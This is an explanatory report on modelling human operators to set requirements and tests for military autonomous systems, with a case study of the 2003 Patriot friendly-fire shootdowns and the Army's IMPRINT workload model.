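# Modelling the Human Operator to Set Requirements and Tests for Military Autonomous Systems

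## What a model of the operator is and why tests of autonomy need one

A military autonomous system is an aircraft, vehicle, vessel or weapon that can pursue a goal for some time without a person steering it. People still choose the goal, watch the system, correct it and, where the design allows, stop it. Anyone who does one of these jobs is an operator. An operator model is an explicit description, usually one a computer can run, that predicts what an operator will notice, remember, decide or do. Engineers use these models to work out, for example, how many drones one person can supervise or how often a crew needs refresher training, ideally before anyone has built the system.

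Testers need such models because a test of the machine alone does not show whether the machine and its crew will succeed. A drone may find every vehicle on a test range and still fail in service because the person who receives its reports reads them too late or believes the false ones. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) observes that testing has concentrated on the technical artifact and not on how it fits together with its operators. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the available models and measures of human-autonomy teams (people and autonomous systems that share a goal and coordinate their actions) as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

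The operator matters no less when the machine is more independent. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave the example of an underwater minesweeper in its April 2024 guidance. A person who can only start the minesweeper's mission needs to understand that mission more deeply than a person who can correct it on the way. An operator with a working link can wait until the vehicle strays from its search lane and then correct it, but an operator without one has to work out before launch what the vehicle will do about a strong current or a mine-shaped rock. Testers who count only how often the operator touches the controls would therefore underestimate how hard it is to launch the vehicle and wait.

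### Knowledge, skills and abilities

Personnel specialists describe what a person brings to a job as knowledge, skills and abilities, or KSAs. A sergeant who operates a surveillance drone, for example, knows that it flies home along a preset route if the radio link drops, and where that route crosses other traffic. Many hours of practice have given her the skill to keep a moving truck in the camera's view while she reads a message. Even before she enlisted, she had the ability to rotate a map in her head, which she now uses to match the map to a camera that points backwards.

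The distinction matters because each shortage has a different remedy. A briefing can supply missing knowledge, and simulator time builds skill. If the job demands more spatial ability than most recruits have, the service must select different people or redesign the screen. Sources use the word "abilities" differently, though. SEBoK's *Human Systems Integration*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, includes abilities among the things that training develops, while many personnel specialists use the word only for lasting aptitudes that training changes only a little.

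Designers often leave this until late. Carretta and King complain that human factors engineers typically focus on designing the system and pay little attention to the skills and abilities its operators will need.

### What an operator can run short of

KSAs change over months and years. Other limits bite within a single minute.

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one moment. If the sergeant hears a new grid reference while she is reading out a radio frequency, she may well forget one of them or swap two digits. She may also pause a search to answer a call and forget to restart it. Long-term memory holds far more, including what she learned in training, but she may remember a lost-link procedure she last practised eight months ago a minute too late, or remember an outdated version. Researchers can now write equations for failures of both kinds of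 memory.

Attention determines which of the things in front of the operator she processes. A fuel warning can glow in the corner of the screen for forty seconds without her seeing it because she is following a truck. An engineer who checks only that the warning lit up will still pass the display.

The operator's mental model is her internal picture of how the drone works, which she uses to predict what it will do. If she believes that the drone climbs before it turns for home, but it actually turns at once, she will clear the wrong piece of airspace without hesitating. Such errors are hard to catch by watching her, because an operator looks equally confident whether her mental model is right or wrong.

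Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next, and it can fail at any of these stages. The sergeant may miss that the drone has changed mode. She may see the new mode but not realise that the drone has abandoned its search. Or she may realise that but not foresee that the fuel will run out before the convoy arrives. According to *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US Air Force, a person with a machine as a teammate has to follow not only the outside world but also the machine's status, the validity of its data, who currently has which task, and how her own actions will affect the machine's.

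Workload is the demand that tasks place on these limited resources. An overloaded operator slows down, drops less urgent tasks, or accepts the machine's proposals without checking them adequately (automation bias). Too little work is also a hazard, because people monitor a machine poorly when it almost never errs. Workload depends on the kind of task as well as the number. Zacharias and colleagues draw on psychological work that separates intuitive recognition from deliberate analysis. Recognising a familiar pattern seems to use little or no working memory, so it should add little to workload and hold up fairly well when workload rises. Reading, remembering and weighing options draw on working memory, so they should add to workload and get worse as it rises. These predictions come from theory, so a designer would still have to check them on the actual console.

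Fixing one problem for the operator can create another. Zacharias and colleagues imagine a designer who displays the machine's mathematical calculations so that the operator can understand its decisions. The extra figures clutter the screen and make critical information harder to find, which demands more attention and adds to the workload. The service may also have to select or train people who can follow the mathematics. Without a model that relates the operator's understanding to attention, workload and training time, nobody can tell in advance whether the change would help overall.

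### Approving and vetoing

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a computer does the direct control. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed levels of automation in 1978 to describe how much the computer does. Zacharias and colleagues describe a later scheme that divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so a drone can search entirely on its own and still leave every choice of target to its operator.

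The Department of Defense uses a coarser division for testing. With a human in the loop, a person approves or rejects each of the machine's recommendations. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds and a person steps in only for exceptions. With a human out of the loop, the machine runs without oversight.

Approving and vetoing make different demands on the operator. An operator who approves each action is prompted every time and has to judge the recommendation from the evidence on the screen. Her typical error is to agree out of habit. An operator with a veto may get no prompt, so she has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and act in time. If she does nothing, the machine carries on. The Pentagon accordingly advises testers of an approval system to concentrate on the interface and whether it lets people make informed decisions. For a veto system, it advises them to check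 whether the machine detects anomalies and raises an alert, and whether the person responds effectively.

For systems with no human oversight, the same advice is to verify that the machine acts reliably within the scope of the human's "commanded intent". As the minesweeper example shows, a person forms that intent using a mental model of the vehicle, and a test that starts at launch will miss any mistake in the intent. One system may also pass through all three arrangements in a single mission, so the Department of Defense wants testers to cover the transitions, as well as the case in which the designers expected a person to intervene and nobody did.

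Having a person present does not guarantee that the person will exercise judgement. In missile defence, according to the guidebook, an operator may have too little time to respond effectively, or may blindly trust the system or blindly refuse to trust it. The services want calibrated trust, which means that operators rely on the system only as much as its performance in the conditions at hand justifies.

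### Requirements, measures and thresholds

A requirement states what a system must do. A measure is the quantity a tester observes to find out whether the system does it, and a threshold is the value that separates a pass from a fail. *Define Requirements*, a Pentagon acquisition text, describes the threshold as the minimum value the user judges acceptable for a capability that satisfies the mission need. Many requirements add an objective, a more ambitious value beyond which, by the Department of Defense's definition, further gains are not worth the money.

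*Requirements Rationale*, from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, gives a good example of a requirement for a Marine Corps heavy-lift aircraft. In one period of darkness, a unit of 28 aircraft must carry 73 external loads, weighing up to 27,000 pounds each, over 110 nautical miles from ship to shore. The measure is the probability of mission success, with a threshold of 89 percent and an objective of 90. The 89 percent would mean little without the distance, the loads and the darkness. But the example specifies nothing about the crews, such as how much training they have had or how long they have been awake.

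The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, distinguish two levels of measure in a glossary. A measure of performance captures how well a system carries out its function, for example how many seconds the sergeant takes to notice a lost link. A measure of effectiveness captures how well someone accomplishes the operational task, for example whether the convoy got its warning in time. A result can be good on one measure and poor on the other.

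Good measures of people are harder to find than good measures of aircraft. DOT&E's *Quantitative Mission-focused Measures* calls for explicit formulas, safe and affordable tests, and measures whose good scores correspond to good performance in operations. Speed of approval fails the last condition, because an operator who approves everything unread gets the best score. A tester would have to pair it with the share of bad recommendations that the operator rejects.

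Autonomy makes requirements harder to write, which the Department of Defense illustrates with a robot arm. Engineers who are not specialists in autonomy write contradictory requirements that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool. Or they remove every requirement about the arm's decisions as untestable, so the designer doesn't learn what the arm needs to do. Requirements for operators can go wrong in much the same ways. "The operator shall maintain situation awareness" doesn't specify anything a tester can count or time. A requirement that scripts every button press leaves no operator judgement to test.

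Developmental testing happens during design and checks compliance with contractual requirements, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report on the Department of the Air Force. Operational testing puts typical users in realistic conditions, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) now sets detailed rules for it for autonomous systems. If the contract sets no requirements concerning the operator, developmental testers have little reason to look for problems there, and any shortfall may appear only when an ordinary crew first uses the system.

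### The chain from task to test

An operator model, built from the operator's tasks, helps a tester by predicting a limit. That limit is used to set a requirement, and the requirement is used to design a test with people.

The sergeant's interrupted search can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Analysts begin with her tasks. Zacharias and colleagues advise them to study both experts, who can name the difficult and unplanned events, and the less experienced people who will actually do the job. *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*, from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's acquisition staff, recommends a Target Audience Description, which defines those users and so limits the performance anyone can reasonably demand of them.

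Next, a modeller simulates how such a person remembers a paused task. Suppose the model predicts that one operator in five forgets to resume the search after an interruption of more than a minute. This predicted limit matters because the mission involves interruptions of up to two minutes. The requirement might then be that operators from the target audience shall resume the search within 15 seconds in at least 95 percent of cases after an interruption of up to two minutes. The designer can meet it by adding an on-screen reminder, improving training, or letting the drone continue the search alone. The 95 percent has to come from what the mission can tolerate, not from the model. The model shows that the unaided operator will fall short of that figure and that long interruptions are the condition to test.

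In the last step, real people operate the console, and testers check whether the crew and machine meet the requirement and whether the model's predictions were correct. The second check validates the model by comparing its predictions with human data that the modeller did not use to build it. (Testers also use "validation" to mean assessing whether a system meets the operational need.) If the crew passes but the model is wrong, the pass still holds for the conditions tested, but the model is not a sound basis for extending it to other conditions.

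Tests with trained crews are expensive, come late in development, and can cover only a few of the situations a crew will meet. A model of the operator can run through thousands of situations while the design is still on paper and identify the few worth testing with a real crew. Any limit it predicts still needs such a test, because people behave less regularly than equations. The Department of Defense cautions that its methods for measuring human-autonomy teams assume predictable and generalisable human responses, which may not hold under stress.

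Operator models come in three main kinds. Lists of attributes set out the knowledge, skills and abilities that a job requires. For example, the Naval Medical Research Unit Dayton reviewed task analyses of military drone work to find the skills and abilities most critical for flying the aircraft. Task simulations break a job into steps, give each step a duration and a workload, and run the sequence many times to see where the crew falls behind. Cognitive architectures simulate mental processes, including how a memory fades and how long it takes to retrieve, and generate the operator's behaviour from them. A list of attributes mostly provides a standard for choosing and training people, whereas both kinds of simulation produce times and error rates that a tester can compare directly with a crew's.

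## The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. Patriot's software had labelled both aircraft as missiles. Earlier tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified what its radar tracked. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, reviewed that history in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). He found that the Army had assumed operators could compensate for the misclassifications but had never tested whether they could. The Army therefore relied in combat on a crude model of how operators would perform.

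A Patriot battery's software classifies each object on the radar by its flight path and other characteristics. Two soldiers in a truck-mounted control station see the results as symbols on their screens. An operator must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode, but can only veto shots in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace, where misidentification is more likely. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, Patriot's role in Iraq was to intercept ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but it had no assigned role against aircraft.

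### The Tornado

At 2:48 am local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, reports that a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the object with IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that sends a coded signal which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

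The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they saw little of the wider air picture.

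Sources disagree on how long the crew had to decide. The inquiry put it at about one minute and thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different events, though neither source says so. In a minute, the crew could have asked another unit or watched the track turn, but in ten seconds they could barely have read the symbol and sent one IFF query.

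### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, some units switched their launchers to standby so they could take a second look before firing. On 2 April a battery reported a ballistic missile near Karbala, in central Iraq, to its battalion's command centre. A second battery, closer to the front, then detected the supposed missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Hawley reports that the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready would fire. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. A designer needs to know which, because training can correct a wrong mental model, but a lapse of memory calls for a reminder or a lock on the launcher.

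Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that operators at both batteries and the command centre had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference had produced a track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor's own seeker then found the F/A-18 nearby. The question may stay open because none of the battalion's data recorders were working, as Riggs (2004) reported in *Blue On Blue*, a Texas television investigation.

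On either account, agreement between the batteries made everyone more confident. But when two radars share a cause of error, their reports are not independent, so the second report should have added little confidence. The Army's initial operational test could not have exposed this problem. DOT&E noted after the war that the test had only one flight simulator and so could cover only one battery at a time.

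Riggs's sources described another battery, about 100 miles to the south, whose screens showed a second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Its officers had been ordered to launch but had more time. They checked the flight data, which would show whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, and did not fire. The battery that killed the pilot could have called up the same data, but its missiles launched before anyone checked.

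### Rare errors and many aircraft

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. US Patriot units fired on 11 targets, two of which were friendly aircraft. That is one wrongful shootdown for every 20,500 sorties, but 18 percent of all engagements. Even a very rare error can account for a large share of engagements when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

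Wrongful shootdowns are rare, which makes them hard to find by ordinary testing. At the wartime rate, about one in twenty exercises with 1,000 friendly flights each would produce one. A tester who wants to know how crews handle a misclassified aircraft therefore has to stage the misclassification.

The count of shootdowns also leaves out the times crews judged correctly. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If that is accurate, operators ignored or rejected nearly all of them, and the two shootdowns were the exceptions. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate the operators' error rate.

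### Watching and believing

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. He described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Psychologists had studied this kind of boredom since the Second World War. In an experiment for the Royal Air Force, published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in one-second steps. Twelve times in each half hour the pointer jumped a double step, and the watcher had to press a key. Watchers missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. This decline in detection is called the vigilance decrement.

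The vigilance decrement doesn't explain the shootdowns very well, even though Patriot crews watched for far rarer events than Mackworth's subjects did. In both shootdowns, the crew noticed a symbol and acted on it without checking whether it was right.

Automation bias fits the crews' behaviour better. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with 80 students in a simplified flight simulator, half of whom had a computer aid for monitoring the instruments. On six events that the aid failed to point out, students with the aid responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. The students were in no danger and knew that the instruments were always accurate, whereas a Patriot crew had to call up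 the contrary evidence while a missile seemed to be heading for them. The experiment makes the crews' behaviour unsurprising, but its percentages can't be applied to a Patriot battery.

Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed knowledgeable people and watched crews train. In their view, the Army had created this bias over many years. As engineers automated more of the engagement, the operator went from controlling the system to monitoring it. In automatic mode, the operator had few points at which to influence a decision short of stopping it. Training did not change to match. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites an Army board that criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. It adds that a trainee could pass every task in sequence and still have no idea how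 to fight the air battle. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions, and its culture encouraged them to react quickly and trust the system.

Hawley had set out the dangers in a working paper in 1992, so his explanation is hard to dismiss as hindsight. An Army investigator who read the paper after the war told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Hawley himself is more cautious, writing that his field is very good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make but very weak at predicting when and how often. People setting requirements need to know how often those errors will occur.

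### A requirement that could have been tested

According to Hawley, Patriot's designers and testers paid little attention to which jobs automation left to the operator, or to whether people could do them. They could have specified how much experience a crew needed, what it had to know about the software's errors, and how much time it needed to judge a track.

Knowledge is the least simple of these. Test results on misclassification never reached the training courses. According to an internal Army report cited by Riggs, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait. Yet soldiers in the battalion that later shot down the F/A-18 had seen many false tracks themselves. They knew that the system made mistakes but had no reliable way to recognise one, and a written exam on the software's limitations would not have revealed that gap. The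 manufacturer's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, and the F/A-18's symbol did not resemble any they had seen.

Experience is hard to specify directly. Hawley and colleagues cite estimates that expertise in a complex activity takes 5,000 to 10,000 hours of practice, but those come from general research on skill, not from Patriot crews. It is safer to test crews with a set level of experience and measure what they can do.

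A testable requirement might have read as follows (the numbers are invented). In a simulated battle with realistic friendly traffic, crews with typical experience shall hold fire on at least 95 percent of friendly aircraft that the software labels as missiles, and engage at least 95 percent of real missiles. They shall make each decision within 30 seconds of the symbol appearing, without knowing in advance which errors the test contains.

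The requirement needs both percentages because a crew that never fires would satisfy the first, and a crew that always trusts the software would satisfy the second. If crews' true success rate were only 95 percent, they would hold fire in all of 59 staged misclassifications less than 5 percent of the time, since 0.95 to the 59th power is just under 0.05. The calculation assumes independent trials, so testers would have to spread them over many crews. They should also repeat the test, giving crews one minute to decide and then ten seconds. If good crews pass at one minute and fail at ten seconds, more training is unlikely to be enough, and the engineers will have to make the software more selective or give the operator clearer evidence sooner.

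### Was it really the equipment?

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command attributed the Tornado's loss to the aircraft's IFF and found no negligence by the crew. The British inquiry agreed that a reply from the encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement. It also listed firing doctrine, training, the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation and the aircraft's route among the contributory factors. The Defense Science Board also began with the encrypted IFF, which it said had performed very poorly, and with the weak links between air-defence systems. It then turned to Patriot's largely automatic operation and to operators trained to trust the software.

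This explanation is strong for the Tornado. A working IFF would have saved the aircraft even if the crew were badly trained, whereas better training would only have improved its chances. But the board also said the IFF had performed poorly in many earlier exercises. If friendly aircraft often fail to reply, a missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, and a crew that knew this might have hesitated to fire.

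IFF explains much less about the F/A-18 shootdown. If Hawley is right that the track was false, there was no aircraft at that position to answer a query. The launch also depended on an order whose effect the tactical director did not foresee. Riggs reports that the next day, the same battery's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and it had lost contact with the command centre. Its officers had authority to fire but didn't, because they no longer trusted the system. The equipment was no better than the day before and communications were worse, so the change in the crew's beliefs probably explains why they held fire. The comparison is imperfect, though, because 15 simultaneous missiles are harder to believe in than one.

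Equipment and communications largely explain why false symbols appeared and went uncorrected, but not why two of those symbols led to launches when so many others did not. Hawley holds that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and he traces their mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. A better IFF was badly needed, but it would have left crews unprepared for errors that IFF cannot catch.

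### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took the quickest remedy and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place, although a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. The Army also added a control called Weapon Safe, which, when switched on, prevents the system from firing until an operator explicitly consents. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes this control as a step back from fully automatic engagement.

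Training changed less. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews how to query the system's classifications. Hawley's team also demonstrated a course built on deliberate practice, in which an expert coaches trainees through hard cases and corrects them as they go. The results were positive, and units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

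Later assessments did not find the changes sufficient. Hawley found that friendly-fire shootdowns were still "all-too-frequent" in a test of PDB-6, a software upgrade meant to correct the faults exposed in Iraq. The Army had not trained the test crews properly, so the result could not show how much of the problem lay in the software. But the Army's own evaluators concluded that the upgrade required more of operators than the current training standard provided. In 2010 DOT&E reported that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' capabilities and training.

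According to Hawley, the Army had still not substantially lengthened the training by 2017, and it moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially in unscripted situations that crews had never practised.

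## Working out the crew's knowledge, skills and abilities: task analysis and the Army's IMPRINT model

Analysts use task analysis to find out which jobs automation leaves to a crew and whether ordinary soldiers can do them. Patriot's designers neglected both questions. Analysts break the mission into tasks, work out what each task demands of a person, and turn those demands into a list of knowledge, skills and abilities (KSAs). The US Army also puts such tasks into a simulation called IMPRINT, which predicts when they will overload a crew.

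### From the mission to the list

Suppose the sergeant's drone has to find rocket launchers hidden among civilian trucks. Analysts divide the mission into phases, such as planning the route, searching, identifying a truck and reporting it. They then divide each phase into tasks small enough to have a clear beginning and end. For each task they note what triggers it, what information it needs, how long it takes and what happens if it goes wrong.

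A list like this will include "identify truck" but not how the sergeant decides what she is looking at. To find that out, analysts use cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for identifying the decisions in a task and the cues behind them. One is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s, partly from interviews with fire commanders. An interviewer asks an experienced operator to recount a hard case she handled herself. They then go through it again, and at each decision the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen and what a novice might have got wrong. The sergeant might say that she looks at how low the truck sits on its springs and whether people keep away from it, and barely looks at the shape of the load. Experts can't always explain what guides them, so analysts also watch them work.

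People who know the job then rate how much each task depends on each KSA, how often the task comes up and how serious failing it would be. A KSA used in only one rare task can still rank near the top if failing that task would kill someone.

Finally, analysts decide whether selection, training or design should supply each KSA. An instructor could explain the cue about the springs in an afternoon, but using it through a moving camera takes practice. Software that measured how low each truck sits could make both the knowledge and the skill unnecessary. If the engineers later drop that software to save money, someone has to tell the trainers to put the skill back on their list.

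The list also helps testers explain failures. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, recommends that evaluators of human-machine teams look first at the abilities of the person and the machine. On the human side, these include training, experience, attitudes and mental workload.

### Skills for working with an agent

Much of the research on teamwork skills assumes that everyone on the team is human. In *There's no "I" in HAT* (human-agent teaming), Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) asked what skills people need when a teammate is an agent, meaning a robot or program that acts with some independence. Without running an experiment, they collected skills that earlier studies had linked to good human teams and added findings from research on automation. They sorted the results by the agent's responsibility and the team's complexity. Responsibility grows with the number of tasks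 people delegate to the agent and the risk of delegating them. Complexity grows when, for example, teammates are far apart or one person works with several agents.

They treat both features as sliding scales, because one machine can have very different degrees of autonomy in different tasks.

| What the operator needs | When it matters | Main evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of teamwork and of team roles; a preference for working in teams | Always | Studies of human teams |
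| Understanding of what the agent can do and what it perceives | Always | A framework for trust in automated cars |
| Confidence in managing agents | Always | Research on how people use and misuse automation |
| Adaptability; skill in managing a team's work | Agent has more responsibility | Research on human teams |
| Calibrated trust, and monitoring to match | Agent has more responsibility | A theory of trust in human-robot teams |
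| Seeing things from the agent's point of view | Agent has more responsibility | Research on humanlike robots and on cross-cultural training |
| Monitoring teammates' performance | Team or task is more complex | A study of human teams |
| Openness to experience | Team or task is more complex | A study of human teams |
| Overcoming the assumption that the agent will act like a person | Team or task is more complex | A paper on skills for human-machine teams |

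The evidence for most of these skills is indirect. For example, Rebensky and colleagues cite a link between openness to experience, a personality trait, and creativity in human teams, and then argue that open people will be more willing to let an agent work without overriding it. That is plausible, but open people might also be slow to override an agent that is wrong, as the Patriot crews were. A service that used this trait to reject recruits would need to show that it predicts performance with the actual machine.

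The tables also differ from the discussion. Rebensky and colleagues write that openness matters more when agents are more autonomous or have riskier tasks, but list it under complexity in the tables. They do the reverse for adaptability. An analyst could derive two different lists from the same paper, so the lists are best used as candidates to check.

Their seven-step task analysis is more directly useful. Analysts describe the tasks, list the human's and the agent's separately, and record what each must do to help the other. Next they identify which tasks depend on each other and choose how control will pass between human and agent. For instance, the machine might reassign tasks when the operator is busy, or the operator might do all the assigning. Analysts then rank the tasks by importance, derive KSAs from the critical ones and link them to the team's goals. If the KSAs are too demanding,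 analysts can change the division of work instead of the training. They would probably have to repeat some of this analysis after a major software update, because developers can change an agent much faster than people can learn.

### How IMPRINT scores workload

The Army Research Laboratory developed IMPRINT, the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool, partly to find out whether one person can do two of the tasks at once, which a KSA list doesn't show. An analyst draws the mission as a network of tasks and gives each task a range of possible durations, a chance of error and a consequence of error, such as repeating the task or failing the mission. The computer runs the network many times, with different durations and errors each time. It reports how long the mission took, how often it succeeded and how heavily each crew member was loaded.

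*A Procedure for Collecting Mental Workload Data During an Experiment* (Mitchell, Abounader and colleagues, 2009) traces the workload scores to Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, which holds that simultaneous tasks draw on the same limited supply of mental resources. IMPRINT divides these resources into four channels: visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor (movement, including speech). *Mental Workload and ARL Workload Modeling Tools* (Mitchell, 2000) calls the basic version VACP, after the channels' initials. For each task, the analyst picks the best-fitting description on each channel's scale and uses its score. McCracken and Aldrich published the original scales in 1984 for a study of an Army helicopter.

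In this example, a soldier is steering a ground robot through its camera when she receives a message with a grid reference. The scores below are invented and use scales from 0 to 7.

| | Visual | Auditory | Cognitive | Psychomotor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering the robot | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Hearing the message | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Steering while hearing it | 5 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 22 |
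| Reading the message | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Steering while reading it | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 22 |

If she steers for a minute and hears a ten-second message halfway through, her total rises from 12 to 22 for ten seconds and then drops back. One common rule treats a channel as overloaded when its sum exceeds 7, the most that a single task can score. The sums for her eyes, ears and hands are within the limit, but her cognitive sum is 8, so the model flags those ten seconds.

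A written message gives the same total of 22, although she has to look in two places at once. IMPRINT's more advanced version therefore adds a penalty when tasks compete for the same resources. A simplified penalty might be half the combined demand on each shared channel. The spoken message shares only the cognitive channel with steering and scores 22 + 4 = 26. The written one also shares the visual channel and scores 22 + 9 = 31. With an overload threshold of 30, the analyst would accept the spoken message and reject the written one. But the spoken message breaks the single-channel rule, so the result can depend on which rule the analyst chooses.

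The analyst can also specify what an overloaded soldier does next, such as delaying a task, dropping it or handing it to someone else. Other settings adjust times and accuracy for the soldiers' aptitude, how often they train, and stressors such as heat, noise, lack of sleep and protective clothing. Suppose protective gloves lengthen the minute of steering to 72 seconds, and messages arrive at random, on average every three minutes. The chance that at least one arrives while she is steering rises from 28 to 33 percent, so an overload becomes more likely even though the gloves don't make listening any harder.

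### Could a tank's gunner also control a robot?

In the 2000s the Army planned a family of lighter vehicles called Future Combat Systems. *The Effects On Operator Performance And Workload* (Joyner, 2006) describes the planned tank platoon, which would have three vehicles, each with a commander, a driver and a gunner, and one uncrewed reconnaissance vehicle with no dedicated operator. In 2005 Diane Mitchell of the Army Research Laboratory used IMPRINT to work out which crew member should control the uncrewed vehicle. She assigned its tasks to the driver and the gunner and compared how often each crew member was overloaded.

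The gunner had the fewest overloads, so Mitchell concluded that the gunner could take over control of the robot. But Chen and Terrence (2008) point out in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* that the simulated gunner sometimes stopped looking for targets in order to control the robot, which could be catastrophic in battle. The gunner was consistently overloaded when steering the robot by remote control. Mitchell's conclusion therefore depended on a robot that could mostly drive itself, which an engineer could have made a requirement.

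Joyner tested the idea with people in a simulator. They searched for targets as a gunner, either with no other duties or while watching a robot's video, managing a semi-autonomous robot or steering one remotely. They found an average of 13.6 targets when they had no other duties and 9.3, almost a third fewer, when they were also steering a robot. Participants found 80 percent of the robot's targets when they had only the robot to manage, but 67.5 percent when they also had to act as gunner. These results support Mitchell's warnings more than her recommendation.

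They also show that workload can be a poor stand-in for performance. Chen and Terrence report that participants found remote steering the most demanding, but detected the smallest share of the robot's targets, 53 percent, when the robot was semi-autonomous. A designer comparing only the workload ratings would have expected better detection with the semi-autonomous robot than with remote steering. Participants may have paid less attention to the robot's camera when they didn't have to steer, though the figures aren't enough to confirm that.

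Joyner found that people with high spatial ability tended to spot more targets, which suggests selecting gunners for it. An experiment by Chen and Terrence suggests that design could also help. They gave participants an aid that reliably signalled the direction of hostile targets by touch. Gunnery improved, and the gap between people with high and low spatial ability appeared to narrow. But participants with the aid noticed fewer neutral targets, which it did not signal. Tests of such an aid should therefore also measure how well operators notice things it does not signal.

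In a third experiment, the aid made mistakes. False alarms did more harm to people who rated their control of their attention as high, and missed targets did more harm to people who rated it as low. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error only by allowing more of the other, so the best setting for the aid may depend on whom the service selects.

### Six soldiers in a simulator

In May 2008, Mitchell and colleagues compared the IMPRINT models with soldiers. Six soldiers at Aberdeen Test Center formed two tank crews and played eight missions in a simulator adapted from the video game Unreal. The models had predicted that combining radio communication with other tasks, such as following the battle on a map, would cause mistakes.

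The platoon leader made mistakes of this kind. He missed a grid reference on the radio because he was looking for another on his map. He then gave his platoon the wrong coordinates and missed a second message while trying to correct them. Yet he reported that his tasks were going well or that he had more than enough time for them. The platoon sergeant, who also controlled a drone, rated every mission "all tasks going well". He missed a threat and a roadside bomb, crashed the drone into a tree, and fell asleep during the seventh mission.

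The model correctly predicted the kind of mistake, but the soldiers' ratings did not show the high workload it had predicted. Testers who relied on the ratings would have missed the problem. The trial doesn't establish that high workload caused the errors. Mitchell and colleagues note that the sergeant may have had too little to do, although he made most of his errors while handling the drone alongside other tasks. IMPRINT's overload thresholds flag high scores, so they do not detect boredom.

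The comparison has other weaknesses. The trial's main purpose was to collect voice recordings for another project, so the soldiers had to talk over the radio even though the planned vehicles would also have digital messages. The soldiers rated their workload only when the simulation paused, often after doing several things, so the researchers could not match ratings to particular combinations of tasks. Mitchell and colleagues also did not compare error rates between the combinations that the model scored high and those it scored low, so we can't tell how often its warnings are false alarms.

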